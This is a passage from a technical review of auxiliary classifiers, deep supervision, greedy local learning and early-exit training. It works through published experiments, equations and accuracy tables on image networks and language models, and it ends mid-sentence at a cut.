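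The evidence that auxiliary classifiers act as regularizers is weaker than the evidence against the gradient account. A regularizer should narrow the gap between training and test error, whereas a higher plateau could also come from better optimization. The batch normalization result is also ambiguous, because normalizing a head can help the head itself learn and so change the gradient passed back to the main network. The paper also treats this result as weak support for the idea that batch normalization is a regularizer. This reasoning is partly circular, because it uses the same result as evidence for two hypotheses, each of which makes the other more plausible.

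The tests also don't rule out that auxiliary classifiers reduced vanishing gradients in older networks. Inception v3 used batch normalization, which also helps control vanishing gradients, but the original GoogLeNet did not. In addition, removing only the lower classifier leaves the upper one, which still gives gradients a shorter path to the first layers than the main output does.

### Class labels on shallow layers

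Both accounts depend on class labels being a suitable target for intermediate layers. *Contrastive Deep Supervision* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) disputes this. The first layers of an image network normally detect simple features such as colours and edges, and only the last few represent categories. A classifier on a shallow layer trains it to produce category features before the network has had enough layers to build them well, which can harm the final classifier. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) also warns that attaching simple classifiers to the hidden layers of very deep networks may reduce performance.

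Zhang and his co-workers respond by replacing the label loss on intermediate layers with a contrastive loss. They make two altered copies of each image, for instance by changing its colours or turning it grey. A projection head on an intermediate layer, made of convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, turns each copy into a vector $z$ of length 1. For copies $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

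$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)},$$

where $k$ runs over all other copies in the batch and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. Take a batch of two images, which gives four copies, with $\tau = 0.5$. If all the vectors are equally similar, the loss is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. If a copy has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with both copies of the other image, the loss falls to about 0.34. The head thus has to recognize an image despite the alterations, which requires no class labels. The last layer still trains on the labels with ordinary cross-entropy, and the projection heads disappear after training.

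The other response keeps the labels on intermediate layers but makes the classifiers learn from each other. In the knowledge synergy method of Sun and colleagues, every auxiliary classifier contains the same type of building block as the trunk, and training minimizes the main loss, the auxiliary losses and a synergy loss. For each ordered pair of classifiers with predictions $f_m$ and $f_n$, the synergy loss adds the cross-entropy

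$$H(f_m, f_n) = -\sum_c f_m^c \log f_n^c ,$$

summed over the classes $c$. A stop-gradient on $f_m$ means that only classifier $n$ moves towards agreement in this term, while the term for the reverse pair moves classifier $m$. Sun and his co-workers also tried matching in one direction only, from deep classifiers to shallow ones or from shallow to deep, but matching in both directions worked best.

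The effect on a single classifier follows from the gradients. With all loss weights equal to 1, as in the paper, the label loss contributes $f_n - y$ at the logits, where $y$ is the one-hot label, and each other classifier contributes $f_n - f_m$. With $K$ classifiers, the sum is zero when

$$f_n = \frac{1}{K}\Big(y + \sum_{m \ne n} f_m\Big).$$

The effective target is therefore the average of the label and the other classifiers' predictions. Suppose the second of three classes is correct and the two other classifiers predict (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The target is then about (0.17, 0.77, 0.07) instead of (0, 1, 0). This resembles label smoothing, another technique from the Inception v3 paper, which mixes the one-hot label with a uniform distribution to keep the network from becoming overconfident. Here, though, the softened target depends on the image and gives more weight to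 the wrong classes that the other classifiers rate as more likely. It approaches the one-hot label only if those classifiers become confident of the correct class.

On ImageNet, the synergy method raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 2.38 percentage points over the main loss alone. Sun and his co-workers gained 0.60 points from strong auxiliary classifiers without the synergy method. On ResNet-152, the synergy method raised accuracy by 1.47 points. Of the four ResNet-18 networks they compared, the one trained with the synergy loss had the highest training error and the lowest test error. This is more direct evidence of regularization than the Inception v3 tests provide, but it applies to auxiliary classifiers and the synergy loss together.

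Zhang and colleagues tested both responses on ImageNet, alongside plain deep supervision, which trains the auxiliary classifiers on labels alone. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct.

| Training method | ResNet-18 (%) | ResNet-34 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main loss only | 69.21 | 73.17 | 75.30 |
| Plain deep supervision | 69.54 | 73.29 | 75.37 |
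| Knowledge synergy | 71.32 | 74.01 | 76.47 |
| Contrastive deep supervision | 72.85 | 76.19 | 78.25 |

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the contrastive method improved ten networks by 2.7 to 4.5 points. Plain deep supervision did not help when the researchers reused a trained ResNet-50 for object detection. Average precision was 37.3 with deep supervision and 37.4 with training on the main loss alone.

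These gains don't establish that labels are the wrong target for shallow layers. In most experiments, Zhang and his co-workers used two contrastive losses, and one of them, SupCon, uses class labels to decide which images belong together. Intermediate layers therefore received label information in some of the experiments meant to support withholding it. The contrastive method also processes two altered copies of every image, so extra augmentation may explain part of the improvement. Finally, a loss that rewards ignoring colour changes seems poorly suited to preserving colour features, unless the projection head discards the colour information and lets the trunk keep it.

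Labels still supervise intermediate layers in the synergy method, yet accuracy rises. Part of the harm from plain deep supervision may therefore come from weak heads, as Sun and colleagues' comparison of simple and complex auxiliary classifiers suggests.

### Networks with shortcuts and normalization

Residual connections weaken the original case for auxiliary gradients. During backpropagation, a residual block multiplies the gradient by $I + J^\top$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the block's correction, so part of the gradient passes through unchanged. Batch normalization helps keep the rest at a useful scale. Sun and colleagues note that modern image classifiers usually converge easily and rarely have auxiliary classifiers.

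Kornblith (2019) retrained a range of ImageNet networks without auxiliary heads, dropout or label smoothing. Except for NASNet-A Large, the retrained networks were at most 0.5 per cent less accurate than the published versions, and some were substantially more accurate. This suggests that few of these networks depended heavily on an auxiliary head, although the experiment can't isolate the effect of auxiliary heads because it removed several techniques at once.

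The gains from plain deep supervision in Zhang and colleagues' experiments also look more like regularization than a fix for weak gradients. On ImageNet they shrank with depth, from 0.33 points for ResNet-18 to 0.12 for ResNet-34 and 0.07 for ResNet-50, but weak gradients should be a bigger problem in deeper networks. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, at 0.56 to 1.52 points. That dataset has far fewer training images, and regularization usually helps more when data are scarce. Still, differences of about 0.1 points are easily within the variation between training runs, and the CIFAR-100 gains showed no clear trend with depth.

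*LION-DG* (Kim, 2026) initializes the weights $W$ of linear auxiliary heads to zero. Each head sends the trunk the gradient $W^\top(p - y)$, where $p$ is the head's prediction and $y$ is the target, so this gradient is zero at first. The head's own weights still receive a gradient, and as they grow, the auxiliary loss gradually starts to affect the trunk.

Kim tested this on a residual network and on a DenseNet, in which layers receive the concatenated outputs of earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, the DenseNet reached 70 per cent training accuracy 8.3 per cent sooner than with ordinary random weights in the auxiliary heads. If early auxiliary gradients were useful in such a network, delaying them should have slowed it down. But final accuracy did not improve: it was 80.6 per cent against 81.1 for the DenseNet and 87.2 against 89.4 for the residual network, averaged over three runs. Every network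 in the comparison had auxiliary heads, so the experiment tests when their gradients should start and not whether the heads are worth having. The accuracies are also well below what good networks achieve on CIFAR-10. (Kim attributes to Lee and colleagues a schedule that raises the auxiliary weight from 0 to 1, but the 2014 paper describes one that lowers it.)

*FMCE-Net++* (2025) compared networks with and without an auxiliary head, using ResNet-50 and the smaller ShuffleNet v2 on four image collections, with five runs per setting. The head improved accuracy throughout, though ResNet-50 gained only 0.13 points on MNIST with the best of several loss weights. Choosing the best weight tends to overstate a gain this small. The head is also part of a method for judging whether a network's feature maps have converged, so the result may not apply to an ordinary auxiliary classifier.

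Deep supervision may help more in networks that remain hard to optimize. *Multi-Exit Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2025) studied networks that learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Deep versions are difficult to train even though their curves include a term that works like a residual connection. Adding an exit at each layer and training on a weighted average of all the exits' losses consistently reduced prediction error on mathematical functions, simulated physical systems and real data. However, an early exit often gave the best prediction, so part of the advantage may come from being able to choose a shallower model.

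Auxiliary losses also remain common in image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. In *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer Learning for Chromatin-Sensitive PWS Microscopy* (2025), three auxiliary heads with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 improved the Dice score, a measure of overlap between the predicted and true regions, by 0.59 per cent. Removing them from the complete system lowered the score by 1.24 per cent, and training with them took 30 per cent fewer epochs (passes through the data) to reach 95 per cent of final performance. The paper reports weak gradients in the first five epochs without the auxiliary heads, which gives the gradient account some direct support here. *GET* (2026) reports that a weight of 0.5 worked best for the auxiliary head in another segmentation network, and attributes the lower accuracy at higher weights to conflicting gradients.

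The objection about shallow layers is weaker for these two networks because their auxiliary heads sit in the decoder, the later part of the network that turns features back into a full-size map. By that point the earlier layers have already extracted features from the image, and each auxiliary head predicts the same kind of map as the main head.

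## How early classifiers can discard information that later layers need

A classifier on an early layer trains that layer to make the classes easy to tell apart there. Its loss does not reward passing on details that only deeper layers could use to improve the prediction. If the layer drops those details and no connection bypasses it, later layers can't recover them. Both classifiers here predict the same label after different amounts of computation, whereas the one-unit trunk had to compromise between two different targets.

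*End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024) gives an example with points in a plane. One class lies on a circle of radius 3, mostly to the right of the centre, and the other on a circle of radius 1, mostly to the left. A network with nonlinear layers can separate them perfectly by their distance from the centre. But if the first layer is linear, it may train only on the loss of a linear classifier attached to it, plus a penalty on large weights. Both classes are symmetric about the horizontal axis, so the best linear rule ignores the vertical coordinate, and the penalty shrinks the weights on that coordinate towards zero. The layer then gives the same output for (0.5, 2.96) and (0.5, 0.87), which lie on different circles, so later layers cannot tell which class either point belongs to.

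In this example, the weight penalty removes the vertical coordinate because the classifier does not need it. Without the penalty, the coordinate might remain, as verb tense did in Ravichander and colleagues' networks. An early classifier therefore makes information loss possible, but only experiments can show how much a real network loses.

### One extra classifier at six depths

In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) wanted a network that could stop early on easy images, which requires classifiers at intermediate layers. To test how such classifiers affect the final one, they added a single intermediate classifier at one of six evenly spaced positions, weighted both losses equally and trained on CIFAR-100.

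In a residual network, adding an extra classifier reduced the final classifier's accuracy by up to 7 per cent relative to the same network without it. The reduction was larger when the extra classifier was placed earlier. In a DenseNet, the reduction was much smaller.

An intermediate classifier does not always hurt a residual network. Zhang and colleagues found small gains from plain deep supervision on the same data set, and GoogLeNet's auxiliary losses had a weight of 0.3 instead of 1. The loss weight and the position and strength of the classifier head probably all matter.

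Huang and colleagues conjecture that the early classifier "collapses information" that later layers need. They measured accuracy but did not measure what information the layers contained. Gradient conflict could cause the same drop in accuracy if the early layers kept the information in a form less suited to the final classifier.

### Dense connections as a bypass

A DenseNet concatenates the outputs of earlier layers, so a later layer can read features from before the point where the early classifier had its strongest effect. The layer with the classifier is therefore no longer a cut in the sense used in the first section. In the coin-flip example, a head that received only the two ReLU units could not determine $a$ when the flips agreed. With a dense connection to the layer before those units, it can read $a$ directly.

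Residual networks also have skip connections, but these protect information less well because the network adds the outputs instead of concatenating them. A sum can cancel information that concatenation would preserve, as with the two paths that carried $a$ and $-a$.

Even in a DenseNet, an early classifier influences the features that later layers read directly, because its gradient flows back into all the layers before it. Still, Huang and colleagues found that with dense connections, the final accuracy hardly depended on where the intermediate classifier was placed.

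Their network also keeps features at several resolutions, which solves a different problem. Classifying a whole image requires coarse features that summarize large areas, but the first layers of an image network work on a fine grid. An early classifier therefore performs poorly even if it does not harm later layers. In the residual network, the accuracy of the intermediate classifier made large jumps just after the pooling layers that make the grid coarser. The multi-scale network computes coarse and fine features side by side from the first layer, and its classifiers use only the coarsest ones. On CIFAR-100 it was more accurate than a DenseNet with several classifiers at every computing budget tested. That DenseNet already had the bypass, so the coarse features probably explain much of the difference.

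### Training every block on its own loss

In the experiment with one extra classifier, the final loss still trained the early layers. Greedy local learning removes that influence. It divides the network into blocks, puts a stop-gradient between them and trains each block only on the loss of its own auxiliary head:

$$h_k = F_k\big(\operatorname{sg}(h_{k-1})\big),$$

where $F_k$ is block $k$ and $\operatorname{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. The usual motive is practical. The computer has to store activations for only one block at a time, which saves memory, and different machines can train different blocks without sending gradients to each other. For the question of lost information, it is the extreme case, because later layers have no way to correct what earlier ones keep.

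In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (2021), Wang, Ni and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 in this way, with a pooling layer and a linear classifier at the end of each block. The test error was 10.30 per cent with two blocks and 24.59 per cent with 16, compared with 7.37 per cent for ordinary end-to-end training.

Linear probes showed that the early layers of the locally trained networks separated the classes much better than those of the end-to-end network, but separation hardly improved after the first block or two. The end-to-end network improved at every stage and overtook the locally trained networks near the end, so early separability was a poor guide to final accuracy.

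The researchers then estimated how much information about the image and the label each layer carried. For the image, they trained a small decoder to reconstruct it from the layer's activations and used the reconstruction quality as the estimate. For the label, they trained a new 32-layer residual network on the frozen activations and used its test accuracy, which comes closer than a linear probe's accuracy to measuring how much label information remains.

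In the end-to-end network, the estimated information about the label stayed level from the first layer to the last, while the estimated information about the image fell gradually. In the locally trained networks, both estimates dropped within the first few blocks. The end-to-end network is a useful control because its steady label estimate shows that feeding deep activations into a new network doesn't by itself lower the estimate.

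A second experiment used composite images, each with a handwritten digit at one of 64 positions on a photograph. Each network learned to recognize either the digit, its position or the background. End-to-end training preserved the information relevant to the network's task, while local training with four blocks usually preserved less of it.

Under Wang and colleagues' information collapse hypothesis, an early block is too small to extract everything in the image that bears on the label, so it keeps what its own classifier can use and discards the rest. The early layers of an end-to-end network can't extract everything either, but they don't have to separate the classes immediately. They can therefore pass on more information, most of it irrelevant, for later layers to filter.

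### A loss that rewards keeping information

If the hypothesis is right, a local loss should also reward a block for preserving its input. Wang and colleagues proposed a loss, called InfoPro, that does this while giving less value to irrelevant detail. They define a nuisance as anything that affects the image but says nothing about the label, such as the weather in a photograph of a car. With $r^*$ for the nuisance about which the activations $h$ hold the most information, the loss is

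$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\big[-I(h;x) + \beta\, I(h;r^*)\big].$$

Nobody can compute $I(h;r^*)$ directly, since that would require separating everything irrelevant from everything relevant. But it has an upper limit. The activations depend on $y$ and $r^*$ only through the image $x$, so

$$I(h;x) \;\ge\; I(h;r^*) + I(h;y \mid r^*) \;\ge\; I(h;r^*) + I(h;y).$$

The first step is the data processing inequality, and the second holds because $y$ and $r^*$ are independent. Hence $I(h;r^*)$ is at most $I(h;x) - I(h;y)$, and substituting this into the loss gives

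$$\mathcal{L} \;\le\; -\alpha(1-\beta)\, I(h;x) \;-\; \alpha\beta\, I(h;y).$$

In practice, a decoder's reconstruction error estimates the first remaining term and a classifier's cross-entropy estimates the second, so the block trains on a weighted sum of the two. If the image fully determines the label, the gap between the bound and the true loss is at most $\alpha\beta\,[I(x;y) - I(h;y)]$. The bound is therefore exact when the block has kept all the label information, and it can loosen as the block loses more.

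The paper describes the loss as discarding irrelevant information, but the formula does something milder. When the bound is exact, $I(h;x)$ is the sum of $I(h;y)$ and $I(h;r^*)$, so

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\big[I(h;y) + (1-\beta)\, I(h;r^*)\big].$$

The researchers kept both coefficients of the bound at or above zero, so $\beta$ is at most 1. The block is therefore never penalized for keeping a bit of information about the weather, though it is rewarded less for that bit than for one about the label. It discards irrelevant detail only if it lacks the capacity to keep both.

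The table gives test errors for the 32-layer network on CIFAR-10. The convolutional head has one convolution and two fully connected layers. The contrastive loss pulls together images with the same label.

| Loss on the early blocks | 2 blocks (%) | 4 blocks (%) | 8 blocks (%) | 16 blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, linear head | 10.30 | 16.07 | 21.19 | 24.59 |
| Cross-entropy, convolutional head | 8.69 | 11.48 | 14.17 | 16.21 |
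| The same with reconstruction | 8.13 | 8.64 | 11.40 | 14.23 |
| Contrastive loss with reconstruction | 7.76 | 8.58 | 11.13 | 12.75 |

Reconstruction helped in every column, as the hypothesis predicts, but the better head helped more. With 16 blocks, replacing the linear head reduced the error by 8.4 percentage points, and adding reconstruction reduced it by another 2.0. Extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. A deeper version of the 110-layer network, with linear heads and the same computing cost as InfoPro, still had a 17.35 per cent error with 16 blocks, compared with 9.90 per cent for contrastive InfoPro.

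The results also fit the idea that dense connections act as a bypass. With linear heads and 16 blocks, a DenseNet's error was 5.8 points higher than with end-to-end training, while a 110-layer residual network's error was 12.4 points higher.

On ImageNet, the researchers tested InfoPro only on networks split into two blocks, where it matched end-to-end training. ResNet-101 had an error of 21.85 per cent with InfoPro and 22.03 per cent with end-to-end training, and InfoPro used 39 per cent less memory. These results are weak evidence about networks split into many short blocks, which lost the most accuracy on CIFAR-10.

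In *Scaling Supervised Local Learning with Augmented Auxiliary Networks*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024) got much closer to end-to-end accuracy with many blocks, without reconstruction. They built each auxiliary head by copying the structure, but not the weights, of a few evenly spaced later layers. Their 110-layer residual network, split into 55 separately trained blocks, reached 93.96 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with heads of up to six layers, compared with 94.61 for end-to-end training and 86.95 for their own run of InfoPro. With two-layer heads, it reached 90.98 per cent. On ImageNet, a ResNet-101 split into 34 blocks reached 76.70 per cent, compared with 77.34 for end-to-end training.

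An explicit reward for keeping information is unnecessary if the head is similar enough to the layers it stands in for. Such a head can use much of the information that the later layers could use, so training the block on the head's loss tends to preserve that information. However, every block now trains through several extra layers, which makes the method less local and requires more computation.

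### Local learning in language models

Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, measured the same gap in transformers with 125 million and 400 million parameters. They split each model into two or four blocks of equal depth and trained it on about 20 tokens per parameter. Every block except the last had an auxiliary head that predicted the next token. The last block kept the model's output head, and all comparisons use that head's loss on held-out text.

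End-to-end training gave a loss of 2.771 nats (units of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) per token for the smaller model and 2.418 for the larger. The table shows how much local training added to each loss.

| Model and number of blocks | Feedforward head | Transformer head | Transformer head, two-token target on first block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 2 blocks | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 125M, 4 blocks | 0.132 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
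| 400M, 2 blocks | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| 400M, 4 blocks | 0.112 | 0.075 | 0.062 |

A gap of 0.062 nats means that the model gives the correct token a probability about 6 per cent lower, as a geometric average over tokens. The gap more than doubled for every type of head when the number of blocks rose from two to four. With four blocks, the larger model had the smaller gap for every type of head, but with two blocks it did so only for the feedforward head. Two model sizes, with one run per setting, are too few to establish how the gap changes with scale.

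The pattern within the models resembled that in the image networks. With four blocks, the first block's own loss was almost as low as the last one's, and the blocks in between added little. Moon and colleagues call this representation myopia, meaning that each block predicts the next token itself and does little to prepare features for the blocks above it.

Adding one transformer block to each auxiliary head again helped, closing 22 to 41 per cent of the gap. It lowered the losses of all the blocks but did not widen the differences between them, so the blocks above the first still contributed little. The comparison also does not account for the computation the heads add. With four blocks, the transformer heads increased training computation by 78 per cent for the smaller model and 39 per cent for the larger. End-to-end training with the same computation could have used more text, which would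 probably have widened the gap.

The two-token target, a form of multi-token prediction, trains an auxiliary head to predict the next token and the one after it at each position. Using this target on the first block alone gave the lowest loss in all four settings. Using it on all three auxiliary blocks of a four-block model was worse than using next-token heads. The gap was 0.082 nats for the smaller model and 0.086 for the larger, compared with 0.078 and 0.075 with next-token heads.

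Moon and colleagues suspect that predicting the second token forces the first block to preserve longer-range information, which the many layers above can still use. Near the output, they suspect, too few layers remain to make up for the less accurate prediction of the next token. This explanation is plausible but untested. Two identical runs in the study differed by about 0.0025 nats, so the larger four-block model's improvement of 0.013 nats is well above the noise, but the smaller model's improvement of 0.004 nats may not be.

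A local loss meant to preserve information about the future can favour an easier signal that also satisfies it. This happened with a contrastive target, where the head had to pick out the block's own future activations from a set of alternatives, a task that should require features that predict what comes next. When the alternatives came from the same text, the block could solve the task by recognizing positions alone. The contrastive loss fell to about 0.09 nats, compared with 8.3 for guessing, but the final output learned almost nothing and its loss stayed above 7. The researchers then drew the alternatives from the same position in other texts and added the ordinary next-token loss, but the block combined position with a rough fingerprint of the document. The gap for the smaller model with two blocks rose to 0.154 nats, larger than the 0.132 gap with four blocks and the weakest heads.

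### Whether the information is really gone

Representation myopia doesn't prove that the first block discarded information. As Moon and colleagues note, each block's loss shows that later blocks failed to improve on the first, which could also happen if the information were present but the local losses kept those blocks from learning to use it. A more direct test would freeze the early blocks and retrain everything after them end to end.

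Sakamoto and Sato trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a local loss on each residual block. They then found the point where linear separability stopped improving and retrained the later layers jointly, using ordinary backpropagation.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Local losses throughout | 89.9 |
| Local losses, then later layers retrained end to end | 90.8 |
| End to end throughout | 94.8 |

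Retraining recovered only 0.9 of the 4.9 points. If the early layers had kept the missing information in a form that was hard to use, several layers trained jointly should have recovered more of it. This small recovery and the drop that Wang and colleagues measured with a new 32-layer network are the best evidence that useful information was lost.

Retraining the later layers is still not a conclusive test. The locally trained network eventually separated its training images perfectly. If the early layers had already made those images easy to classify, the retrained layers had little error left to learn from, even if the activations held further details that would have helped classify new images. Wang and colleagues' label estimate may have the same weakness, because it is also the test accuracy of a network trained on labels. Fitting the later layers on labelled images that the early layers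 had never seen would be a cleaner test.

The decoder avoids this problem because its target is the image, not the label. Its reconstructions were worse in the locally trained networks, so some detail had become unavailable to it. But the decoder had only two convolutional layers and was trained for only ten passes through the data, and a stronger one might have recovered more. All of these tests measure what a particular network can recover with a particular amount of data, not Shannon information.

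Sakamoto and Sato also tracked the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other, including nonlinearly. In the first layer of a small locally trained network with linear heads, dependence on both the image and the label rose and then fell during training. With two-layer heads it did not fall, which matches the example with the two circles. In ResNet-18, however, dependence on the label also fell in the middle layers under end-to-end training, while it stayed high in the last layers. Later layers can't recover label information that a full layer has lost, so a fall in this statistic can reflect a change in the form of the information rather than its loss.

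A further experiment rewarded every layer for staying dependent on the image. The dependence statistic rose throughout training for both image and label, but test accuracy fell, and a weaker reward brought no improvement either. Preserving more information is not enough by itself, since a layer that copies its input keeps everything but makes the image no easier to classify. This result seems to contradict the benefit of reconstruction in InfoPro, but the two methods measure information differently and use different heads and blocks.

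Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Local Learning with Successive Gradient Reconciliation*, explain the gap without appealing to lost information. In a network of two layers, each with its own loss, let $\epsilon$ be the difference between the gradient that the second loss would send to the first layer's weights and the gradient that those weights actually receive from the first loss. Under some conditions on the shape of the second loss $L_2$, with lowest value $L_2^*$, they prove that after training step $i$

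$$L_2^{(i+1)} - L_2^* \;\le\; (1-\alpha\mu)\big(L_2^{(i)} - L_2^*\big) + \alpha\,\lVert \epsilon^{(i)} \rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is half the first layer's learning rate and $\mu$ is a constant. End-to-end training makes $\epsilon$ zero, and the loss then approaches its minimum. If the mismatch keeps a constant length, the bound levels off at $\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2/\mu$. This is only an upper bound, so it removes the guarantee of reaching the minimum without proving that training will fail to. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, derive a similar floor for another local method, the Forward-Forward algorithm, where each layer has to learn from inputs that keep changing as the layers below it train.

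Yang and colleagues reduce the mismatch by adding a term to each layer's loss. The term is the squared distance between the layer's gradient at its input and the previous layer's gradient at the same activations. No gradient passes from one layer's weights to another's. They report accuracy competitive with end-to-end training on ImageNet, with more than 40 per cent less memory. The improvement supports their account, but it doesn't rule out information collapse. Early layers that follow a mismatched gradient may discard useful features, and matching the gradients could prevent that too.

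## Training the trunk and the exits together, separately or in stages

In greedy local learning, early layers receive no gradient from later losses. In networks with exits, each exit's gradient usually reaches all the layers below it, and designers have to decide when in training this should begin. At run time, an image typically leaves the network at the first exit whose highest softmax probability reaches a threshold. A lower threshold lets more images leave early, which saves computation but usually lowers accuracy.

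Kubaty and colleagues compare three training regimes:

| Regime | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | trunk alone, on the last classifier's loss | exits alone, on the frozen trunk |
| Joint | trunk and exits together | none |
| Mixed | trunk alone, on the last classifier's loss | trunk and exits together |

An exit trained in the disjoint regime is a probe whose predictions are also used as outputs, so its accuracy measures how well a classifier of that size can predict from the layers of an ordinary network. In the other two regimes, training the exits also changes the layers they take as input.

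The table gives ImageNet accuracy, averaged over three runs, for ViT-T, a small image transformer with 12 blocks. A budget of 25 per cent means images use, on average, a quarter of the trunk's full computation.

| Regime | 25% budget | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 10.22 | 35.15 | 61.23 | 71.61 |
| Joint | 36.39 | 61.89 | 68.08 | 68.39 |
| Mixed | 35.91 | 62.96 | 70.79 | 71.20 |

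Joint training more than triples the accuracy at the smallest budget but lowers it by about three points at the largest. Mixed training avoids most of that drop. At the full budget, it scores 0.41 points below disjoint training, which is within the variation between runs.

On smaller image collections, mixed training beat disjoint training even at the full budget, by 75.88 to 73.79 per cent for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and by 70.25 to 63.99 per cent for a ViT-T. This fits the view that auxiliary losses act as regularizers, which matter more when data are scarce. But some of the gain may come from extra training, because mixed training trains the trunk a second time and no regime in the study gave it a second round on the last loss alone.

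The order reversed for a larger transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained further on CIFAR-100. At the full computation budget, disjoint training reached 89.95 per cent, mixed 88.23 and joint 87.85. At 35 per cent of that budget, disjoint training still did poorly, reaching 28.50 per cent against 73.38 for mixed training.

### Which exits steer the trunk

Kubaty and colleagues use four measures to explain these differences. The first, gradient dominance, is the cosine similarity between the gradient $g_i$ of one exit's loss and the gradient of the total loss:

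$$\mathrm{GD}_i = \cos(g_i,\, g_{\text{total}}).$$

They interpret a high value as a sign that the exit dominates training. In a ResNet-50 trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the middle exits had the highest values under joint training and the last exit had the highest under mixed training.

However, a cosine measures agreement in direction and ignores length. If three exits have the gradients (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0.1, 0.1), their sum is (3.1, 3.1). The third exit then has a cosine of 1 and the others only 0.71, although the third contributes almost nothing. The ratio $g_i \cdot g_{\text{total}} / \lVert g_{\text{total}} \rVert^2$ would be a better measure of influence, since it adds up to 1 over all exits. In this example the ratios are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.03. Middle exits could also have high cosines simply because their gradients resemble those of both their shallower and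 their deeper neighbours.

Two results suggest more directly that mixed training already favours the deep exits. Increasing the loss weights with depth improved accuracy at the full budget by 1.06 points under joint training but by only 0.25 under mixed training. Rescaling each exit's gradient added 0.71 points under joint training and nothing under mixed training. But joint training with the depth-increasing weights still reached only 66.07 per cent, compared with 67.24 for plain mixed training, so the reweighting closed about half of the gap between plain joint and plain mixed training.

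### Comparing the trained trunks

The second measure, mode connectivity, tests whether two trained networks are essentially the same solution. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can compute the same function with their weights in a different order. The researchers therefore look for the reordering $\Pi^*$ that brings the weights $\Theta_B$ of one network closest to the weights $\Theta_A$ of the other, and then measure the loss along the straight line between them:

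$$\Theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\Theta_A + \lambda\,\Pi^*\Theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

If the loss stays low all the way from one solution to the other, both lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the disjoint and mixed networks lay in the same basin, while the joint network lay in a different one.

That result may reflect the networks' starting points more than their exits. Disjoint and mixed training share their first stage, so if both networks came from the same trained trunk, they started the second stage with the same trunk weights. Two jointly trained networks that started from different random weights might also fail to connect, so the comparison needs that baseline.

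Numerical rank, the third measure, describes the activations. Run $n$ images through the network and write the $m$ activations of layer $i$ for each image as one row of a matrix $A_i$. The measure is

$$r_i = \operatorname{Rank}(A_i), \qquad A_i \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times m},$$

which counts the independent directions in which the activations vary, leaving out negligible ones. A layer of 100 units that all output multiples of one value has rank 1. In an ordinary trunk the rank was high in early layers and low in deep ones. When exits could train the trunk, it rose throughout the network, to similar levels under mixed and joint training.

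Kubaty and colleagues conclude that good exits require more expressive layers. A higher rank is consistent with that conclusion, but rank does not measure how useful the directions are. In the example with two coin flips, the raw pair $(a, b)$ and the two ReLU units both have rank 2 over the four possible inputs, but only the ReLU units allow a linear classifier to tell whether the flips differ.

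### Mutual information and the dispute over its estimates

The fourth measure is the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ between the input $X$ and a layer's activations $Z$, which the researchers estimated by random sampling. The estimates for a trunk trained with exits were higher in the early layers and lower in the last layers than those for a trunk trained alone. This effect was strongest under joint training and weaker under mixed training. The researchers suggest that easy images contain little irrelevant detail, so a network that classifies them early does not need to compress them.

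The higher estimates in early layers are not reliable evidence against Huang and colleagues' conjecture that an early classifier makes a network lose information. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates do not always fall from layer to layer, whereas the true quantity can never rise along a chain of layers. In a deterministic network, the true quantity is also infinite or constant, as the first section explained, so differences in the estimates between training regimes must reflect something else.

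The usual suspected cause is how the activations are arranged relative to the estimator's resolution. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates this with 512 data points in four equally common classes. Suppose a layer maps each class to a tight cluster and the estimator sorts the activations into bins. If one bin holds all the activations, the estimate is 0 bits. If each cluster has its own bin, it is 2 bits, and if the bins are small enough to separate all the points, it is 9 bits. Estimators that add noise or smooth the data behave similarly, with the noise width in place of the bin size.

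Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, show how the activation function affects binned estimates. In their smallest model, a normally distributed input $X$ passes through one unit, $h = \tanh(wX)$, and 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 turn $h$ into a discrete value $T$. Since $X$ determines $T$, the estimate is simply the entropy of $T$,

$$I(T;X) = H(T) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

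where $p_i$ is the probability of bin $i$. At $w = 1$ the values spread over all the bins, and the entropy is close to its maximum of 4.9 bits. At $w = 10$ most values are near −1 or 1, and it is about 2 bits. For very large $w$ it approaches 1 bit. The true information is infinite for every nonzero $w$. With a ReLU in place of tanh, larger weights spread the positive values over more bins, and the estimate keeps rising.

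Two networks that compute the same function can also give different estimates, as Saxe and colleagues point out. Take a linear network with one hidden unit, $h = wX$, and an output $vh$. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.1 to $h$ for the purpose of measurement gives

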